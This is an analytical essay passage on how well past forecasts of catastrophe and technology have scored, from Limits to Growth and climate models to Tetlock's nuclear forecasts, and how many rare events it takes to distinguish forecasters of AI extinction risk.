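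### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was a study for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Its team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model that simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds to that capital. Finite farmland and resources limit both loops.

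In the standard run, industry uses up the most accessible resources and has to devote more of its capital to extracting the rest. That leaves less for farming, health care and new factories, so food and industrial output fall, and then population falls. The team also ran eleven other scenarios in 1972, described them all as illustrations of how the system behaves, and declined to call any of them a prediction.

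Critics nevertheless accused the team of a failed prediction. A 1972 review claimed that the book forecast the exhaustion of resources by 1990, and later writers, including some at the United Nations Environment Programme, repeated the claim. Herrington points out in *Update to limits to growth* that the downturns come after 2000 in every scenario the team published, so the book did not make the failed twentieth-century forecast attributed to it.

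Supporters have compared the scenarios with data several times. Graham Turner, in studies from 2008 to 2014, found that the standard run fitted best among three of the 1972 scenarios. Herrington used the team's revised model from 2004 and compared four scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, pollution and welfare. She counted which scenario came closest on each variable and gave every scenario a point when several tied. Her main results were:

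| Scenario | What happens after growth stops | Closest fits | Error in population | Error in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 | −6% | −4% |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | −5% | −2% |
| Twice the resources and very fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 | −5% | −1% |
| The same, with changed social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 | −11% | −1% |

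The best-fitting scenario does not end in collapse, but the next best does. Herrington acknowledges that the two barely differ before 2020, so earlier data give little indication of which is right. On welfare, the fast-technology scenario fit best only because it fell within her tolerance for the rate of change, and she notes that another year of data could alter that result.

Such a comparison gives only weak evidence for one scenario over another, as a rough calculation shows. If the errors in population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the gap between errors of 5 and 6 percent gives a Bayes factor of about 1.06 between the doubled-resources scenario and the standard run. Even between the scenario with the 5 percent error and the stable-world scenario, with an error of 11 percent, the factor is only 1.6. All four scenarios can fit the past well because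 they all describe a growing world up to now.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data. They allowed 35 parameters to change and searched for values that reduced the overall error against eight data series. The error fell 18 percent from the standard run. The adjusted model still produces a collapse from resource depletion, which they place between 2024 and 2030.

There are good reasons to doubt this date. The search raised the fraction of people in the labor force from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible, and lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. The adjusted model also fits the welfare data only about half as well as the standard run. With so many adjustable parameters and so few data series, most of them smooth trends, a better overall fit was almost guaranteed. Nebel and colleagues themselves caution that the timing of the peak is unreliable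 and that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, but the collapse they describe comes after the peak.

The two comparisons imply different causes for the trouble ahead. The standard run fits slightly better than the scenario with doubled resources by Nebel and colleagues' measure, but worse by Herrington's count. The next ten years should be more informative than the last fifty, because the scenarios are now beginning to diverge.

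### Scoring climate models apart from their assumed emissions

Climate scientists have a better record and a better way of checking it. A projection of warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. A physicist can understand the climate well and still be wrong about future emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth.

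Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2019), scored these two parts separately. They collected 17 projections published since 1970 and first compared the projected warming with the observed warming. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square meter. They converted each result into the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide:

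implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If a model projected 0.5°C of warming for a rise in forcing of 1 watt per square meter, its implied response would be 1.85°C. Evaluators can calculate the same quantity from observations and compare the two, even if the modeler expected far too much or too little pollution.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. Of the other seven, four were too warm and three too cool. After the correction for forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

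The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured in testimony to Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. But its forcing grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the scenario overestimated warming per unit of forcing by only about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

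The correction does not always help the modeler. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, first scenario | 0.93 | 0.74 |
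| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's temperature projection was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. Like several other models of the early 1970s, his left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the response too strong. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors canceled. A ranking based only on temperature would have put his projection far above the IPCC's 1990 projection, although the IPCC's physics was better.

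The method assumes that temperature responds roughly linearly to forcing, which fails when forcing changes abruptly. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain enough that a mediocre model can pass as consistent. The correction increased the number of passes, but the average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. Still, predicting warming at all was impressive in the early 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

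Sea-level projections show a milder case of canceling errors. In 1996 the IPCC projected a most likely rise of 8 centimeters over the following decades, and satellites have since measured 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimeters, so its estimates for the other components must have been about 1 centimeter too high in total. The title of Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* therefore slightly overstates their accuracy.

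### Applying the method to oil and famine

Hubbert's main input was the total amount of recoverable oil. With a corrected total, his curve for American production would have peaked about ten years too late, so his success in predicting the 1970 peak resembles Mitchell's. Separating errors in the input from errors in the method is harder here than for climate, because nobody can measure the recoverable total independently, and it changes with prices and drilling methods.

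Ehrlich does badly on this test too. His input, population growth, was about right, but the hunger he expected from it did not follow. He therefore can't blame his error on a wrong input, as Hansen partly can with emissions. The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* assumed too small a stock of resources, as Jørgen Randers, one of the original team, recognized around 1990. Doubling the stock produces the scenario in which pollution causes the collapse, and that response has not yet been properly tested.

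Forecasters can abuse this kind of correction by blaming every failure on their inputs. Hausfather and colleagues were partly protected against this because the modelers had published their assumed carbon dioxide levels in advance and other scientists had estimated the real forcing. Forecasters who never wrote down how their inputs would affect the outcome should not get the same correction.

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI also combine a prediction of how capable AI systems will become with an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if they become that capable. A forecaster who is right about capabilities has earned trust only on capabilities.

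### The argument that doom forecasts always fail

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that closely fitted past population figures and predicted an infinite world population on Friday, November 13, 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date, which has now passed. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when about 4.1 billion were alive, and nearly 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the true number.

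Many people conclude from such cases that predictions of doom always fail and that new ones deserve little trust. They are partly right. Ehrlich and von Foerster both extended a trend without allowing enough for how people would respond, and a new forecast that does the same should lose credibility.

However, the argument is weaker than it sounds as a base rate. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. After 50 failed predictions of doom, the next would have about a 1.9 percent chance of coming true. That lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI and the experts' 3 percent. It would take 261 failures to bring the estimate down to 0.38 percent. The rule treats every prediction as equally plausible, which is plainly wrong, but the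 argument depends on the same assumption.

The failed forecasts also count mostly against people who were sure, so Ehrlich's record gives more reason to doubt people who now put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent than people who put it at 3 percent.

### Could anyone have seen a correct extinction forecast?

One reply to the argument is that nobody could ever observe a correct prediction of human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed a general version of this point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and *Q* the probability that observers survive it. Among the histories in which observers exist afterward, the share that contain the catastrophe is

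*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If the chance of a catastrophe, *P*, is 50 percent and the chance of surviving it, *Q*, is 10 percent, then about 9 percent of survivors (0.05/0.55) will find a catastrophe in their past. Survivors who took that 9 percent as the risk would greatly underestimate it. If *Q* is zero, survivors never find a catastrophe in their past, however large the risk. On this view, we can learn nothing from an unbroken record of failed extinction forecasts, because every surviving observer would see the same record.

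Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that unobservable histories do not bias estimates based on the historical record in the way proponents of the anthropic shadow claim. One way to see the objection is to treat survival as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent a century and another at 50 percent. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 90 percent under the first and 0.1 percent under the second, so survival favors the first by a factor of more than 900. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner whose entire firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

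The objection seems partly right, because our survival was not guaranteed and so should count against hypotheses that made it very unlikely. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but the dispute matters less here because humanity has had advanced AI for only a few years, and a short period of survival is weak evidence on anybody's view.

The reply works only for forecasts of extinction or something close to it, so it doesn't apply to most of the famous failures. If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people, billions would have been left to confirm that Ehrlich was right. The same is true of an oil shortage or an industrial collapse.

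### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. Damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, is the best-supported example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

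Measurements and modelling, as well as the absence of a disaster, support the claim that regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) prevented one. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere began to decline after countries cut CFC production. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Paul Newman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without regulation and found that it would have lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Nobody can check the 2065 figure directly, but scientists have tested the chemistry behind it against the real atmosphere.

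The warning was right about the cause and the direction of the change, but even here the forecasters got important details wrong. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. That revision went the wrong way, and the Antarctic hole then took almost everyone by surprise.

The evidence on the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is more mixed. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. Some of the danger was real, since engineers who set clocks forward in tests found failures and fixed them. A few systems failed anyway, including a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

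But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin used this comparison in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. These advantages probably explain part of the outcome, but they do little to support the predictions of cascading failures in power, banking and transport, because some of those failures should have appeared where preparation was poor.

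Ehrlich can't defend his famine forecast by saying that his warning prompted the work that prevented the famines. Plant breeders in Mexico began developing the new wheat in the 1940s, long before his book. He also wrote that the famines would come despite any crash program, so if a program prevented them, his forecast was wrong about that too.

### Which warnings people remember

The list of failed predictions of catastrophe is also a poor sample of such predictions. Journalists revisit von Foerster's forecast because it named a Friday the 13th, and an obituary writer revisited Ehrlich's because Ehrlich had died. People can also add failures to the list by misremembering what was predicted, as happened with the supposed prediction that resources would run out by 1990.

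People tend to leave successful warnings off lists of doom predictions because they stop thinking of them that way. In 2002 reporters at the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* described how a hurricane could flood the city and kill many of its residents, and Hurricane Katrina did so three years later. The climate projections of the 1970s have also mostly come true, though they predicted warming rather than catastrophe.

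The bias can also favor the pessimists. *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer, 2009) discusses two best-sellers from 1948 that warned of scarcity, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*. Both helped revive fears of overpopulation and are now largely forgotten. A complete list would contain more failures like these and more successes, but nobody knows in what proportion.

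A fair base rate would have to include confident reassurances as well as warnings, but people rarely collect the reassurances. Someone would need to gather forecasts of both kinds before the outcomes were known, and then score every one.

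## How forecasts of ten years or more have scored

Several researchers have tried to score old forecasts in bulk, but the forecasts often did not allow it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, makes long-range forecasts in its own work and wanted to know how far to rely on them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, its researcher Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence in past forecasting exercises and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

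Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One 1964 prediction was that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. The scorers of a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 found no count for that exact year, and people define cities differently.

Most forecasters also left out probabilities, as Hubbert did, so nobody can check their calibration. Forecasters rarely recorded what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted, so nobody can tell how difficult the questions were. They also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the most prominent exercises nor their funders ever went back to check the results.

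To get better data, Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from the team that had done an earlier study of technology forecasts, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. The report, which Mullins completed in 2018, treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A forecast counted as correct if its predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of its horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date.

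This rule gave some odd results. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close. But the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years for a twelve-year forecast, so the prediction counted as a miss. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

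### What counts as a hit

Other researchers have published hit rates for long-range forecasts, mostly about technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores one collection of forecasts and summarizes several others. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expected by 2000. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky) reports on forecasts by three science fiction writers.

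| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies, scored by Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | Event within 30% of the horizon from the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Technologies, scored by Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon from the predicted date | 14% |
| 100 innovations, Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 33 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight experts | About 45% |
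| 18 scenarios for mental health care, 1981 | 30 | Scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| 81 military technologies, 1991–2000 | 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Isaac Asimov | 30 or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 30 or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 30 or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 32% |

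Much of the spread in scores probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required roughly the right date, so a forecaster could name a technology correctly and still fail. Kott and Perconti counted a predicted military technology as achieved if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. A technology that arrived fifteen years early therefore counted the same as one that arrived on time.

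Kott and Perconti took their 81 forecasts from five sources, including a think-tank report and a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. Where a source had said that a technology might arrive if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote the forecast to say that it would arrive. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, as when one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. The 76 percent therefore describes the forecasts as a group, not the skill of any one forecaster.

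They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they call perhaps the more profound limitation. A country that prepares for a weapon nobody builds wastes money, but one that fails to foresee a real weapon may lose a war. They repeated the figure of 76 percent or better in a paper for NATO, Kott and Perconti (2025), *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

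The differences between subjects are more informative, because the same judges applied the same rule to all of them. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 87 percent, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 65 percent. Richard Albright found a similar gap when he scored Kahn and Wiener's list, with about 80 percent for computers and communications and less than 50 percent for everything else. He suggested that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

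Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts can also be estimated, which is rare. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the items on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that share to come true, partly because they listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds that imply probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they gave each of the hundred items a 92 percent chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50 percent chance.

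Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong, so he asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the nonfiction predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for predicting accurately. He judged Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

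The scores depend a good deal on the scorer's judgment. If ambiguous predictions count as misses, Asimov's overall success rate falls from 44 to 35 percent and Clarke's from 47 to 40. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, although people reached orbit in 1961. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore predictions from one Asimov article, and its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten.

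Karnofsky's conclusion that such people are not hopeless seems right, and it is enough to rebut the claim that all long-range prediction is worthless. It doesn't help much in choosing between two forecasters, because the three writers gave no probabilities and answered different questions.

### Specialists and generalists over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking many people for probabilities on the same precise questions. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

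They compared specialists, who had worked or published on a subject, with well-educated forecasters who had not. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 were specialists in borders. The average Brier scores were:

| Questions | Specialists | Generalists | Always giving the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
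| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, all | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Borders, all | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The last column is a hard benchmark to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Both groups beat it overall. Proliferation specialists were clearly better than generalists, but border specialists were not.

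In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues break down the 25-year proliferation forecasts by country. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three that went on to test nuclear weapons, average probabilities of 71 to 75 percent, while generalists gave them 51 to 54. Specialists also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that did not test, such as Saudi Arabia (6 percent against 14) and Iraq (37 against 49). Their forecast for Iran was too high, at 52 percent, but the generalists' was nearly as high, at 46.

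When specialists gave an event more than a 50 percent chance, it failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists, so the specialists were not simply raising the alarm more often. One explanation is that building a bomb requires a limited set of technical and political conditions, which a specialist can learn to check, while borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place.

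Multiplying these average forecasts together, as with Anna and Ben, gives a Bayes factor of about 6.6 in the specialists' favor across 23 places. Survival to 2100 would give a factor of only 1.03 between the XPT's two groups. With a factor of 6.6, an observer who began with even odds would end up 87 percent confident in the specialists. But this calculation treats the countries as independent, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Leaving Pakistan out reduces the factor to 4.7.

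The evidence is weaker than the number of answers makes it look. The statistical test that Tetlock and colleagues used to compare specialists with generalists counts each combination of country, year of asking and horizon as a separate observation. This gives 126 observations, although the event being forecast happened in only three countries. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5 and 25 percent of cases change over 25 years, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

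The answer scale is a more serious problem for studying rare events. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10 percent, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the true figure was closer to zero than to 10. About 65 percent of all answers were zero. On this scale, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI and the experts' 3 percent would both have been recorded as zero.

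Luck may also have affected the result. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia as nuclear powers, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They were more cautious in a later reply to commentators, warning that a chain of proliferation through the Arab world and beyond would quickly have erased the advantage.

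### How fast accuracy falls

As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage, than on proliferation. Brier scores worsened by about 0.005 for each additional year on borders and 0.002 on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues also measured the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year questions, this measure fell on proliferation from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

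Tetlock had earlier written that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the scores behind this remark and found a smaller drop in accuracy than he had assumed. Experts' calibration error rose from 0.023 on forecasts of one or two years to 0.026 on forecasts of mostly three to five years.

Superforecasters may also stay accurate at longer ranges, although the evidence covers only about a year. According to Open Philanthropy, superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped lead, were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters' accuracy at 375 days was close to chance.

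Data from public forecasting sites are harder to interpret. On PredictionBook, where hobbyists record their own predictions, forecasts of more than five years scored better (0.140) than forecasts of less than one year (0.162), probably because users picked easier questions when they looked far ahead. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, scores worsened from 0.151 for less than a year to about 0.17 at longer range. On both sites, events happened less often than users expected, and the gap was larger for distant events. Karnofsky found it difficult to draw conclusions from an analysis of the two sites.

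Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its own predictions by March 2022 and found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, at least among the forecasts its staff chose to make.

Comparing predictions that one person made at the same time partly avoids this problem. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the 2009 predictions were true as false, but almost three times as many of the 2019 predictions were false as true. This fits the idea that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

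Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the forecasters' scores and extended it to 50 and 100 years. They estimated that proliferation specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50 percent after a century, while border forecasters would stop doing so soon after 50 years. The curve is based on only three horizons, and a constant 50 percent is easy to beat when events are uncommon. On the 25-year proliferation questions, a constant forecast of zero received a penalty of 0.12, less than half the penalty for a constant 50 percent.

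### The forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not just as a warning shot. These questions are the closest in the study to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because they concern a disaster with no recent precedent and reach as far as 2097. The average answers were:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
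|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war occurred by 2022, so the specialists, who had given it lower probabilities, scored better. Their average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions was 0.01, against 0.06 for generalists. The difference between the groups' forecasts is statistically significant only at 10 years. Even if the 25-year difference is real, 25 years without nuclear war favors the specialists by a Bayes factor of only 0.89/0.82, or 1.09, which would raise an observer's confidence in them from 50 to 52 percent.

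The specialists' much stronger record on proliferation doesn't help with the long-range estimate, because the two groups gave nearly the same one. An observer who trusted only the specialists would lower the 100-year risk from 42 to 40 percent. For the years after 2022, the specialists' forecasts imply a higher risk than the generalists' do. On average, the specialists gave 40 percent to a war by 2097 and 11 percent to a war by 2022, so once 2022 has passed without a war, the remaining risk is (0.40 − 0.11)/0.89, or about 33 percent. The generalists' averages imply about 29 percent. With so few forecasters, a difference that small means little, but it shows that the specialists, who were less worried about the near future, were not less worried about the rest of the century.

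Forecasters' general views of the world predicted their long-range answers. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher risks, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for 100-year forecasts. On average, specialists and generalists held almost the same views on deterrence, which may be why their 100-year estimates were so similar. Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust have scored better so far, but that reflects a single outcome, the absence of war.

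A single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking of specialists and generalists. If somebody had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, a typical specialist, who gave probabilities of 5 and 11 percent on the two questions, would have had Brier scores of about 0.90 and 0.79. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that specialists would then have averaged 0.85 and generalists 0.73. A war between 2007 and 2022 would have worsened the scores less, since the 10-year forecasts would still have been right, but specialists would have scored 0.40, worse than the generalists' 0.37. The log score, which Tetlock and colleagues prefer for catastrophes, would have penalized the specialists more heavily.

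Such a reversal could easily have misled observers. If the risk of war in those first ten years was 5 percent, the specialists' estimate was exactly right, yet they had a one in twenty chance of looking worse than the generalists.

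## How many rare events it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Twenty-five years without a nuclear war barely changed the odds between Tetlock's specialists and generalists, because a single non-event is weak evidence about a small probability. An evaluator could instead score two forecasters on many unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this is hopeless in practice. They write that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

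In their example, forecaster A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A might have the better track record because A is slightly better calibrated on everyday questions, and still exaggerate rare dangers by a factor of ten thousand.

### Different questions for each forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor use a hypothetical example to show how hard it can be to detect a forecaster who overestimates the chances of rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. They calculate that for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G, each would have to answer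 on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

In their argument, the two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below G's floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. These events make up a fraction ε of the total. On them, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck also affects the scores, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1 per question, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage shows only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage. That requires *N* of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

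These are only orders of magnitude. For a more exact figure, the number of questions that gives F a 95 percent chance of leading is roughly

*N* = 1.645² × (variance of the score difference)/(expected score difference)²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 5 percent of a normal distribution. F's expected advantage under the log score is ε²/4, or 0.000025, and the variance of the difference is about 0.5, which gives about 2 billion questions. For the Brier score the advantage is ε³/3 and the variance about 0.08, which gives about 2 trillion. So the essay's figures were, if anything, too low for the situation it describes.

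### The same questions for both

This setup is unusual because F and G answer different questions, while tournaments normally give everyone the same ones. F may happen to get the unpredictable questions while G gets the easy ones, and this causes nearly all the variance in the difference between their scores. If F and G both answer a question with a true probability above 1 percent, they give the same forecast and receive the same score whatever happens, so the question adds no noise to the comparison.

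That leaves the questions below 1 percent. Let *p* be the true probability of such an event. If it doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *p* on G in log score. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/*p*). Averaged over all values of *p* between 0 and ε, the gains come to ε/2 per question and the losses to ε/4, so

expected difference ≈ ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4 = 0.0025.

The variance comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when an event happens. It is the average of *p* × [ln(ε/*p*)]², which equals ε/4, or 0.0025, the same as the expected difference. Putting both values into the formula gives about 1,100 questions. Under the Brier score, the expected difference is ε²/3 and the variance is about ε³/3, so the formula gives about 800 questions.

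The formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed because it assumes a normal distribution, whereas F's lead grows in tiny steps and drops sharply when an unlikely event occurs. Allowing for this raises the requirement to about 1,400 questions under the log score and 1,000 under Brier. If the questions come from the whole range of probabilities, only one in a hundred has a probability below 1 percent, so both requirements are 100 times larger.

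| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, any probability | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

A thousand questions is still a lot, but F and G are unusually hard to tell apart because they nearly agree about any event with a true probability just under 1 percent. A and B disagree far more. Suppose A gives a probability of 1 percent, and B one in a million, to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. The probability of this result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, under A's forecasts and 0.9997 under B's. The Bayes factor is about 20 in B's favor, enough to take an observer from even odds to 95 percent confidence in B. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to detect an exaggeration of the size that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

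The same arithmetic works for the XPT medians of 0.38 percent and 3 percent. If two forecasters gave these probabilities on a series of questions about independent events, the expected gap in their log scores would reach the equivalent of a Bayes factor of 20 after about 160 questions if 0.38 percent were right, and after about 80 if 3 percent were right.

### What remains of the objection

These calculations depend heavily on the events being independent, and unlikely events often share causes, as India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests did. If the 300 events fell into ten groups whose members always happened or failed together, 300 non-events would count as only ten, and the factor of 20 in B's favor would shrink to 1.1. Short tests also tend to favor the forecaster who gives lower probabilities. If A's 1 percent were exactly right, there would still be a 37 percent chance that none of the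 first 100 events happened, and B would then look better.

A harder problem is finding events that resemble the catastrophe being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would not change their minds at all if an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections has no evident bearing on aliens. An evaluator could collect hundreds of rare events, such as coups, dam failures and record storms, but there are not hundreds of independent events that resemble a catastrophe caused by AI.

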